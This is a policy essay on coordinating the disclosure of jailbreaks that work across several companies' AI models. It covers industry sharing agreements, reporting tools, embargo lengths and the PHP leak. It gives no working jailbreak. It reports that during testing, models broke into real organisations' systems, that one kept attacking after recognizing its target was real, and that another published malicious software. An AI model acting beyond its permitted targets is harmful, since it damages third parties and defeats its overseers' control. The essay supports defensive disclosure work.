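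The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways around a model's safeguards. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission, and members can share details of who is responsible. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. A single case could involve all three if a criminal group used a jailbreak to make a model write unusually good malware.

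The Forum deliberately limits its information-sharing agreement to serious risks to national security and public safety, particularly CBRN weapons and advanced hacking. A jailbreak that only gets chatbots to insult their users would probably fall outside the agreement, even if it worked on every model on the market.

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety or security purposes. A company could run a competitor's jailbreak against its own model, train the model to resist it, or adjust its monitoring to detect it. Nothing on the list would let the company's sales staff show the jailbreak to a customer. But these limits apply to information one member receives from another. Amazon found the Fable 5 bypass through its own testing, so the limits would not obviously have stopped Amazon from going to the government.

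The members must also obey antitrust law, which restricts what competitors can arrange with each other. A discussion of a jailbreak could easily turn into one about when each company will release its next model, or how many requests they should all refuse. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it describes these arrangements only in general terms.

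Sharing is voluntary. The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, and it warns governments against rules that would make sharing information with other companies trigger a duty to report it. The concern is reasonable, although it also serves the interests of the Forum's members. Anthropic may already have created a version of the problem by promising to tell the US government promptly about significant jailbreaks. If Microsoft now told Anthropic about a serious jailbreak of Claude, Microsoft would presumably have to expect Anthropic to tell the government.

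### What the Forum has reported

Nearly a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests about biology or hacking that might come from an honest user or an attacker. In May 2026, the Forum called the first year's results promising and said the shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

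These reports show that the channel exists and that members have used it to share jailbreaks. They don't show how many jailbreaks members shared, which companies shared them, how long sharing took, how quickly the recipients responded or whether any recipient fixed a jailbreak as a result. A member that learns of a transferable jailbreak might warn the other five the next day or two months later, and outsiders could not tell which.

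The Forum could safely publish the number of jailbreaks shared each year and the median time between the first member learning of one and the last member hearing about it. These figures would be of almost no use to attackers, and they would let governments judge whether a voluntary system is fast enough.

The Forum's six members do not include SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, or the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. This is a serious gap, because attackers can choose whichever model is easiest to jailbreak. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with other leading AI companies, and in May it was still working on doing so.

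Independent finders are outside the agreement too. They can report a jailbreak to one member and hope that it tells the others, but they have no right to know whether it did. If it didn't, the finder may assume that all six companies know when only one does.

### One report for many recipients

In a 2025 position paper, Longpre and 33 colleagues proposed that people who find AI flaws file standard reports and follow agreed rules for testing. They also called for disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour, and for shared infrastructure to distribute each report to everyone the flaw might affect. They considered this urgent partly because some jailbreaks work on models from different developers.

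These proposals depend on each other. A researcher who uses a tool to send a report to four developers could get into trouble with any that doesn't offer a safe harbour. And a developer that excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme can ignore a report however well it is formatted.

FLARE-AI, which several of the same people released in 2026, is an attempt to build the infrastructure. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the software blocks the normal report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the material can be illegal. For other flaws, the answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, but a finder can fill in up to 30.

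When the finder names the affected models, the software suggests their developers as recipients, along with suitable coordinators, government agencies and public databases. The finder chooses the recipients and can send them all the same report at once. Longpre and colleagues designed the system to give developers the full technical details and public databases only the public information. The finder can also download the report and send it privately.

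By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports on a central server, which is sensible because a database of unfixed jailbreaks for every leading model would attract thieves. Someone still has to follow the case after the finder submits a report, and the software can pass it to CERT/CC, the coordinator at Carnegie Mellon. Its reports fit CERT/CC's format and include the proposed publication date and a list of affected parties. The design calls for CERT/CC's multi-party process to begin when a flaw affects many developers.

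The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Forum. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI. Most of the experts were in North America and Europe, so the project may have the same difficulty as the Forum in reaching Chinese developers. There is no evidence yet on whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

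A tool that makes reporting easy will also produce more duplicates. Security researchers warned the team that reports with only slightly different prompts or answers could flood the recipients. If a jailbreak is transferable, every duplicate would go to several companies. The researchers suggested software that recognizes reports with similar meanings. This should help, although similar-looking prompts sometimes exploit different weaknesses.

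The finder's plans to publish matter more when several companies are involved. If the finder intends to post the jailbreak on Friday, every company that receives the report needs to know. Of the existing systems surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's collected information about public disclosure. FLARE-AI reports can include whether the finder intends to publish and, if so, when and where.

### Vultron and one report to four developers

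CERT/CC's Allen Householder published a protocol called Vultron in 2022 for when several makers have to handle the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues cite it as a formal model of the coordination problem that FLARE-AI is meant to ease. In Vultron, each participant is always at one of a fixed set of stages and sends the others a standard message when it moves to a new one. The protocol tracks how each maker is handling the report, how far along its fix is, and whether an embargo is in force. It also tracks whether the public knows about the flaw, whether a working exploit is public, and whether attacks have begun.

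Suppose the sentence that gets Alder's library chatbot to reveal the endings of novels also works on chatbots from Birch, Cedar and Elm. The finder sends one report to all four companies and CERT/CC, proposing an embargo. CERT/CC opens one case and asks each company to confirm that it has the report. A week later, the case might look like this.

| Developer | What it has done with the report | Vultron stage of the report | Fix |
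|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Reproduced the jailbreak and started work | Accepted | Ready but not deployed |
| Birch | Reproduced the jailbreak but put other work first | Deferred | None |
| Cedar | Tried the sentence three times and saw three refusals | Invalid | None |
| Elm | Sent an automated reply | Received | None |

With this record, CERT/CC can see what each company needs. Perhaps the sentence works on Cedar's chatbot in only 5% of attempts, in which case three refusals prove very little. CERT/CC can tell Cedar that Alder and Birch have both reproduced the jailbreak and ask it to try a hundred times. If the jailbreak then works, Cedar can change the report from invalid to valid. CERT/CC needs to find a person to contact at Elm. Birch may reconsider its priorities when it learns that Alder has a fix, since it would look bad if only Birch's chatbot still revealed murderers.

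The companies handle their reports separately, but they share one embargo. Suppose Alder deploys its fix and announces it in a blog post that describes the sentence. Alder's chatbot is now fairly safe, but anyone who reads the post can try the sentence on the other three. Under Vultron, the embargo ends for everyone once the flaw is public, so Birch, Cedar and Elm lose the time they expected to have. Alder should therefore deploy the fix and delay the blog post. This is easier for Alder than for a company that distributes software, because attackers can't download Alder's new classifier and study it for clues. However, the slowest company can lengthen the shared embargo for all of them.

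Informal emails are a poor way to manage such a case because everyone involved needs to know which situation they are in, and there are many possibilities. A maker can be in one of four positions: unaware of the flaw, aware of it, ready with a fix or finished deploying one. The three yes-or-no questions about publicity, exploits and attacks have eight possible combinations of answers. A case with one maker can therefore be in 4 × 8 = 32 situations, and a case with four makers can be in 4⁴ × 8 = 2,048, though nobody needs to plan for each one.

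Vultron fits jailbreaks imperfectly because it treats a fix as either deployed or not. Alder's new classifier might reduce the sentence's success rate from 90% to 1%, while Birch's retraining reduces it from 60% to 10%, and both could call the result a fix. The companies should agree on a maximum success rate, and on how to measure it, before any of them reports that it has finished.

The finder may also have missed a fifth company. To find out, CERT/CC would have to invite other developers to test their own models, and each invitation would tell more people about the jailbreak. It makes sense to start with the developers of the most capable models and share the exact wording only with those that agree to the embargo.

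### Proposals for a government role

CNAS would give much of this work to the US government. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. The agencies would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on models across the industry, assess the risk, share information within the government and authorize public disclosure. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

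This would spare finders from having to test a jailbreak on every leading model, the job they are worst placed to do. Government testers could do it without fear of losing access, and officials could compare the results.

The CNAS proposal mentions sharing information across the government but doesn't specify when the affected developers would learn of a jailbreak. The monthly meetings would be too slow for a dangerous one. The process would need a rule that every affected developer gets a report as soon as the testers confirm the jailbreak on its model.

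Some finders and developers would also hesitate to use the process. The National Security Agency protects American systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones, so a finder might wonder whether the agency would always want a jailbreak fixed. Developers have seen the government take a model off the market after a competitor's report. The agency also seems unlikely to promptly brief Zhipu AI on a jailbreak that works on both Claude and GLM-5.3, although attackers could use either model. CERT/CC would find it easier to contact foreign developers, though it also receives US government funding.

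The government already has a clearing house for software flaws. President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 order (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the cybersecurity order put the Treasury in charge of a voluntary clearing house with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Members would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check any they found and help distribute patches.

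Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that most of the order's actions were due within 30 to 60 days. The White House announced the launch of an AI and cybersecurity coordination group in mid-July, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). By August the group was called Gold Eagle, and experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

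The clearing house handles flaws that AI finds in software, and a jailbreak is a flaw in the AI. A bank needs to know about a flaw Claude discovers in its payment system so that it can install a patch, but it has nothing to install if somebody jailbreaks Claude. The Treasury could add jailbreaks to the programme, since AI developers already take part, but it would have to keep those reports from most other members. It would also need people who can reproduce jailbreaks, and CAISI is a more obvious place to find them.

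### One testing fault and four disclosures

A case from summer 2026, which did not involve a jailbreak, shows how four developers handled the same problem at the same time. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for developers, had set up hacking exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden information. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. One fictional company also had the same name as a real website. During the tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems.

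| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews its test records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the three affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta discloses its incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms three incidents after a newspaper reports them |

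Irregular told Sabin, for *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), that it had notified all the "relevant labs" in late July. That is slightly misleading about Anthropic. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that, after OpenAI disclosed a separate breakout, it reviewed 141,006 test runs, found the problem and then informed Irregular. OpenAI (2026) says it heard from Irregular two days later. Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular, according to 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting.

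The private warnings therefore arrived quickly. Irregular knew which developers had used its tests and already had contacts at each of them, an advantage that someone with a transferable jailbreak lacks. Irregular could also check its own records to see which models had reached the internet.

Public disclosure was much less orderly. Anthropic published one day after OpenAI heard about its own incident, while Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organisations that Claude had broken into. Meta's disclosure, reported in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), came the day after OpenAI's. On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). If its later statement is right, it had already told Google by then. Google confirmed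 its incidents seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, on the day *The Wall Street Journal* reported them.

Google said it had made sure the three affected organisations knew, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google also said that the incidents had caused no damage, and Irregular had fixed the fault weeks earlier. The delay mainly harmed the public's understanding of what had happened. Trevor Koverko, a co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told CNBC that developers had no legal duty to publish such results, though they had an incentive to disclose some to get ahead of lawmakers and regulators.

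Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that people had read the announcements as a series of separate breakouts when most of the pattern came from one supplier's mistake. Constantin sees this as a story about managing suppliers more than about what the models can do. A joint notice would have made the common cause clear from the start. But it should not have blamed everything on Irregular, because the shared fault explains how the models reached the internet but not everything they did there. Anthropic admits that Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real, and that Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

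The uneven timing would have been more dangerous with a jailbreak. Anthropic's early announcement didn't help anyone attack OpenAI, Meta or Google, because the problem was in a testing environment that outsiders couldn't use. If Anthropic had described a jailbreak that worked on all four companies' models, readers could have tried it on the other three the same day. The case shows that competitors can receive private warnings within days, but it gives little evidence about whether they would keep an embargo.

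Another testing accident that week led to a more coordinated disclosure. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute noticed that models in one of its hacking exercises had gone beyond the permitted targets. It identified 19 events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, and both had published accounts by the next day. Martin identifies Anthropic's Mythos 5 as a model involved in the institute's tests. Publishing together was probably easier because the institute had run the tests itself and didn't have to wait for either company.

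All four of Irregular's affected clients belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's agreement doesn't clearly cover a fault in a supplier's testing environment, though the models' hacking could count as a capability of concern. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts don't mention the Forum, and the agreement did not lead to a common disclosure date. A coordinator could have proposed a date to all four companies and published a notice that day even if one refused. Irregular was poorly placed to do this because it would have had to pressure its own customers and was partly responsible for the mistake.

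## Setting the length of the embargo

A coordinator that wants four companies to publish on the same day has to choose a date. If it is too early, the slowest company's model will still be vulnerable when the public learns of the jailbreak, but with a longer embargo somebody else may find the jailbreak first, and a company that would rather ignore the report can do so for longer. People in software security have argued for decades about how long an embargo should last, without agreeing on one number.

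### Time limits in software security

Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days from the report to release a patch. If it meets that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. For example, if the vendor releases a patch on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, unless the vendor has asked for a grace period and can release the patch within 14 more days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90, and the grace period is 3 days.

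CERT/CC has allowed half as long, 45 days, since 9 October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000), and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps that limit. It may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help. It also will not wait indefinitely for a fix, because finders who see no prospect of responsible publication often publish on their own to force the vendor to act. A finder who took a transferable jailbreak to CERT/CC would start with the 45-day limit.

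The makers of Linux and similar operating systems share unpublished flaws on private mailing lists, with a much shorter limit on secrecy. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days, with fewer than 7 preferred. But finders are supposed to consider telling the affected software's developers first, so that a fix is ready when the 14 days begin. The Linux kernel's security team more clearly separates fixing a flaw from distributing the fix. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* allows the team to hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, while companies test it and prepare to install it.

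An embargo can also run longer than its official limit. Solar Designer (2023), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, relayed a complaint from Johannes Segitz, a former subscriber to the private Linux list. Segitz thought the 14-day rule led people to share flaws elsewhere first and tell the list only near the end of the embargo, though he acknowledged that information is hard to keep private for long.

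OpenAI sets no time limit on the embargo for flaws that it finds in other organisations' software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says that it usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, or the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted diligently. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), also from OpenAI, explains that its models will probably find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. An open-ended embargo is considerate towards overworked maintainers, but it gives vendors less reason to hurry. Although OpenAI may publish if a vendor is slow, it doesn't let participants in its own CBRN bounty publish if OpenAI is slow.

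| Policy | When the clock starts | Normal limit | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | Report to the vendor | 90 days to patch, then 30 before details | 7 days to patch, then 30 before details |
| CERT/CC | First report | 45 days | Probably shorter |
| Private lists run by Openwall | First message to the list | 14 days | No separate limit |
| Kernel team, in the Linux kernel documentation | Start of the release process, once a fix exists | 7 days, exceptionally 14 | No separate limit |
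| OpenAI, for others' software | No clock | None | May publish without consent |

The 90-day and 14-day limits differ less than they appear to, because 90 days covers writing a fix, while 14 days mostly covers distributing one. Project Zero adds 30 days for users to install the fix. A jailbreak of a hosted model doesn't really need that extra time, because customers don't have to update the model themselves, so the embargo can end sooner.

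Another Project Zero practice would suit jailbreaks. Since July 2025, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team has publicly named the vendor, the product and the date the 90 days expire (Willis, 2025). Attackers would learn almost nothing from a similar notice about a jailbreak, since every leading model probably has jailbreaks. But the notice would put public pressure on the developer from the first week, and nobody would have to work out from press reports who told whom.

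### How long AI researchers have waited

AI researchers have often warned other companies before publishing, but they have rarely said how long before. The clearest exception is *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), which described how to make ChatGPT output text from its training data. The researchers found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days, which they described as standard. The total delay also included the 50 days before they told OpenAI.

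Three better-known disclosures gave no such dates. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented strings of text that jailbroke several companies' chatbots when added to prompts. The researchers told the companies before publishing. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described a weakness in models that accept very long inputs. Anthropic briefed other developers and changed its own systems before publishing. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key* (2024) described a jailbreak that worked on models from several developers, and Microsoft also warned them before publishing. It had tested the models in April and May 2024, so if it warned the developers only after the tests began, they had less than three months' notice.

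The table adds cases from 2025 and 2026, including two that did not involve a jailbreak. The cases show how quickly AI organisations can publish after a private warning.

| Finding | Who received the warning | Date of warning | Date of publication | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data extracted from ChatGPT | OpenAI | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | 90 days |
| Transferable strings of text | Developers of the affected chatbots | Not stated | 27 July 2023 | Not stated |
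| Many-shot jailbreaking | Other AI developers | Not stated | 2 April 2024 | Not stated |
| Skeleton Key | Other AI developers | Not stated | 26 June 2024 | Not stated |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests | Each other | Tests ended in early July 2025 | 27 August 2025 | About seven weeks after the tests |
| Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak | SpaceXAI | October 2025 | August 2026 | About ten months |
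| Models leaving the permitted targets in a UK government test (not a jailbreak) | OpenAI | 3 August 2026 | By 4 August 2026 | One day at most |
| Two flaws in PHP (not a jailbreak) | The PHP project | 11 August 2026 | 21 October 2026 | 71 days |

The known intervals range from one day to ten months, and their length doesn't depend on how dangerous the finding was. The longest was for a jailbreak that produced guidance on chemical weapons, and it lasted that long because the developer never gave a proper answer. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 is not in the table because Amazon never published it, but Anthropic knew about it for at most two days before the government did.

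Researchers could easily include in every write-up the dates when they told each developer about the jailbreak and when each developer deployed a fix. Without these dates, readers can't tell whether the companies warned about many-shot jailbreaking had hours or months to prepare, or use that experience to decide how long the next embargo should be.

### Weighing rediscovery against slow fixes

A simple model shows the trade-off, though its numbers are assumptions and not measurements. Suppose that others find the jailbreak at a constant rate of 1% a day. The chance that somebody has found it within *T* days is then

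1 − exp(−0.01*T*),

which comes to 13% in 14 days and 59% in 90.

Suppose also that four developers learn of the jailbreak on the same day and work on fixes independently. The time each one takes follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 days, so most fixes come fairly quickly and a few take much longer. Under this distribution, a developer that hasn't finished by day 20 still needs another 10 days on average.

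With four developers at work, the first fix arrives after 10/4 days on average. The next takes another 10/3 days because three developers are still working, the one after that takes 10/2, and the last takes 10. The slowest developer therefore finishes, on average, after

10 × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 20.8 days.

Adding more developers lengthens this only slowly. With eight, the average rises to 27.2 days.

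| Length of embargo | Chance that somebody else has found the jailbreak | Chance that all four developers have fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7% | 6% |
| 14 days | 13% | 32% |
| 30 days | 26% | 82% |
| 45 days | 36% | 96% |
| 90 days | 59% | Over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, 14 days is too short, because at least one developer would still be vulnerable in two cases out of three. Extending the embargo from 14 to 30 days raises the chance that every developer is ready by 50 percentage points and the chance of rediscovery by 13. Extending it from 45 to 90 days raises the chance of readiness by only about 4 points and the chance of rediscovery by 23. An embargo of about 30 to 45 days looks sensible for four hosted models, but this depends on the average time for a fix. If fixes took 30 days on average, the slowest of the four fixes would take about 62.

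A high chance that someone else will rediscover a jailbreak is mainly a reason to fix it quickly. It does not by itself justify publishing early, because publication gives the jailbreak to everyone, while rediscovery gives it to one more person or team, who may be honest.

The risk that somebody else will find the jailbreak is also a reason to tell every affected developer on the first day. If that risk is 1% a day and a fix takes 10 days on average, the chance that somebody else finds the jailbreak before a single developer has fixed it is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or 9%. If all four developers are told on the first day, the chance that somebody finds it before they have all finished is 18%. If the finder tells Alder first and the other three only when Alder has finished, the chance rises to 24%. An agreement that stops the finder from warning Alder's competitors until Alder has finished therefore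 adds to the risk, even if everyone keeps the secret.

In the model, developers work at the same speed whether they have 14 days or a year, although decades of complaints about vendors suggest otherwise. A real deadline may lead developers to finish the fix sooner, and that benefit may outweigh the deadline's drawbacks.

### How often people find the same software flaw

Older studies found much slower rediscovery than 1% a day. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 software vulnerabilities and estimated that two or more parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. For Android, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90. Both Android figures imply a constant rate of about 0.25% a day. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is 20%, compared with 59% at 1% a day.

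Ablon and Bogart (2017) of RAND, a research institute, reached a lower figure in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that their owners had kept secret, and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a typical stockpile within a year. The gap between the studies is not surprising, because people who stockpile exploits have reason to choose flaws that others will miss, while the records Herr and colleagues used came from software that many researchers were examining at once. A jailbreak of a popular chatbot is probably more like a flaw in closely examined software, but neither study measured jailbreaks.

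Both studies also predate AI tools that can search code for flaws at scale. A flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, illustrates what these tools may have changed. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer working on PHP noticed the first signs of a memory problem in 2024, but nobody could show how to exploit it. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to use it to run code on other people's servers. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported another way to attack it on 24 August.

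The coincidence is less surprising because Calif was auditing PHP as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. Still, a constant daily rate doesn't fit this history well. About two years passed without a usable attack, and then two teams found one on the same day because both were looking with better tools. Rediscoveries of jailbreaks probably cluster too, for instance just after a model's release, when thousands of people start testing it. An embargo that begins in launch week should therefore be shorter than one for an obscure weakness in an older model, or at least the developer should work on the fix sooner.

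### Whether flaws found with AI are already public

In April 2026, open-source maintainers began arguing over whether embargoes still make sense for flaws found with AI. Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for several large projects, was struggling with a flood of them when writing *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Stanley was tempted to stop keeping flaws secret if a large language model (LLM) had helped to find them, on the assumption that others could easily find them too.

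Stanley's projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but handling so many reports in private was causing accidental leaks. Some developers were also pasting embargoed details into public AI services for help with fixes. If the projects published each report when it arrived, many more people could help.

Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, had already begun to act on the same view. In a reply also titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Tarreau (2026) wrote that embargoes "now play against security", because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He preferred to release fixes immediately and leave unneeded details out of the public notes. He thought people with cheap models could also find flaws discovered with an expensive one, since a determined researcher could run a small model several times and guide it.

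In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Dahlman (2026) defended embargoes, arguing that a flaw someone found with a small model on a desktop computer calls for different treatment from one that Anthropic spent tens of thousands of dollars finding. Dahlman also expected AI to speed up reporting more than secure repair, so abandoning embargoes would interrupt maintainers without getting fixes out any sooner. Other colleagues told Stanley that information typed into an AI service took about six months to reach a new model, which is longer than the embargo. Stanley decided to keep discouraging unnecessary embargoes for now, without abolishing them.

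In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed a firmer rule under which any security bug found by AI should be public, since a bug found with more or less standard tools is not secret. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, thought this was "only 99.9% true", because a skilled person might occasionally guide a tool to a bug that nobody else would find. Still, the kernel team had received up to three reports of the same issue within two days. The kernel's new guidance largely followed Torvalds. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* quotes the rule that people should treat AI-assisted findings as public, because several researchers tend to find them at the same time. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, pointed to maintainers of internet domain name software who seemed to agree.

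Part of this argument applies to jailbreaks. If a finder used an ordinary AI tool and got a working jailbreak in an hour, the developer should assume that other people have it too. Three reports of a technique in two days are better evidence of this than anyone's opinion about how clever it is. To replace the invented 1% with a measurement, developers could publish how often they receive duplicate jailbreak reports, and how far apart, without describing the jailbreaks.

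But the strongest reason for making Linux flaws public does not apply to a closed model. Anyone can read the Linux code, suggest a repair and install it, but outsiders can't retrain Claude or rewrite Google's classifiers. Publishing an unfixed jailbreak would therefore attract many more attackers and very few people able to help. For jailbreaks, "treat it as public" should mean that the developer works as if attackers already had the prompt, while the finder still keeps it private. The deadline could then depend on Dahlman's distinction, with less time for a jailbreak found with little effort and more for one that took experts months.

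### The PHP leak of October 2026

While the PHP flaws were under embargo, the PHP project and its partners spent the weeks after 11 August preparing a fix. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a months-long effort to get patches to the largest web hosts before the public release. A 14-day embargo would have been too short, because a small team had to change parts of PHP that almost every request touches.

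At about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, the CVE identifiers of the two flaws began to circulate online. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, traces them to a since-deleted Hacker News post that also described what an attacker could do and which versions were affected, but not how to carry out an attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the person who posted it had not known of any restrictions. An embargo binds only the people who agreed to it, so once information leaks outside that group, someone who doesn't know about the embargo may pass it on.

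The PHP project published the patches on 21 October. Poireault reports that the project's bulletin gave that as the scheduled date and corrected the forum post, which had said 22 October. But the PHP Foundation wrote that the disclosure had gone well until two days before the target date, which suggests the target was the 22nd. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, also reports that the foundation had to post information earlier than planned. The project probably brought the release forward by a day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday.

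Another problem besides the forum post was that Chainguard, which supplies secured software packages, shipped fixes before the embargo ended. Gooding (2026) reports the PHP Foundation's complaint about this in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports did not hold up and the decision was wrong.

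Amazon's records complicate Barnes's criticism. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) notes that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. At least one attacker therefore knew something about the flaws before the forum post. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. This doesn't settle whether Chainguard was right. The private Linux lists forbid members to give customers a fix early, even without an explanation, because the fix can show attackers where to look.

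Whittaker concluded that the embargo had "largely held", since the feared wave of mass break-ins did not follow immediately. That seems fair for the whole period, because the secrecy lasted for most of the 71 days and gave the largest hosts time to prepare. It failed near the end, when many organisations were involved and a fix was about to come out.

Jailbreak embargoes are less likely to leak because far fewer organisations need to know the secret. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 4% with four developers and 39% with 50 organisations. This is another reason to share the exact prompt only with developers whose models it affects and people helping with a fix.

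A leaked jailbreak could do more immediate damage than the forum post about PHP, because readers of the post still had to find the flaws and build an attack, while someone who reads a leaked prompt may be able to use it at once. The developers should therefore agree on an emergency plan in advance. The PHP team had reserved the right to release early if details became public or attacks began, and AI developers could do the same. They could also prepare a crude classifier that blocks too many legitimate requests but can be switched on within minutes, then replace it with the proper fix a week or two later.

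### Ending an embargo when the fix is partial

*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the PHP project released another set of critical patches in November, partly because one of its October fixes was incomplete. Incomplete fixes are an unwelcome surprise in software but normal for jailbreaks, so an embargo that lasts until a jailbreak stops working entirely could last forever.

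The opposite rule, ending the embargo as soon as a developer announces a fix, is too lenient on developers. Alder might block the finder's exact sentence but miss the same sentence with two words changed. If the finder then published, readers could easily discover the variation, so the fix would protect hardly anyone.

The finder and the developers should agree at the start on what counts as fixed. They could set a maximum success rate, such as 1%, for the original prompts and a set of close variations, and then test each model enough times to be confident that it meets the limit. For a 1% limit, 95% confidence takes about 300 independent attempts without a success. The limit should also depend on the harm. A 10% rate might be good enough for a jailbreak that produces insults, but even 1% may be too high for one that helps people make nerve agents if an attacker can try thousands of times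 unnoticed.

The embargo would end when every affected developer had met the target, or on a fixed date if that came first. The fixed date is necessary because a developer could otherwise keep everyone silent by never meeting the target. One short extension, like Project Zero's 14 days, would be reasonable for a developer that has a fix in testing. A leak or evidence of attacks would let the participants end the embargo sooner.

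A failed fix should not restart the embargo. In a trial that began in 2020, Project Zero planned to add incomplete fixes to the original report instead of opening a new one, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. On the private Linux lists, a follow-up that needs secrecy does start a new embargo, but this does little harm when the maximum is 14 days. With a 90-day limit, a developer that produced three poor fixes could gain most of a year. New variations of a jailbreak should therefore keep the original date unless they exploit a clearly different weakness.

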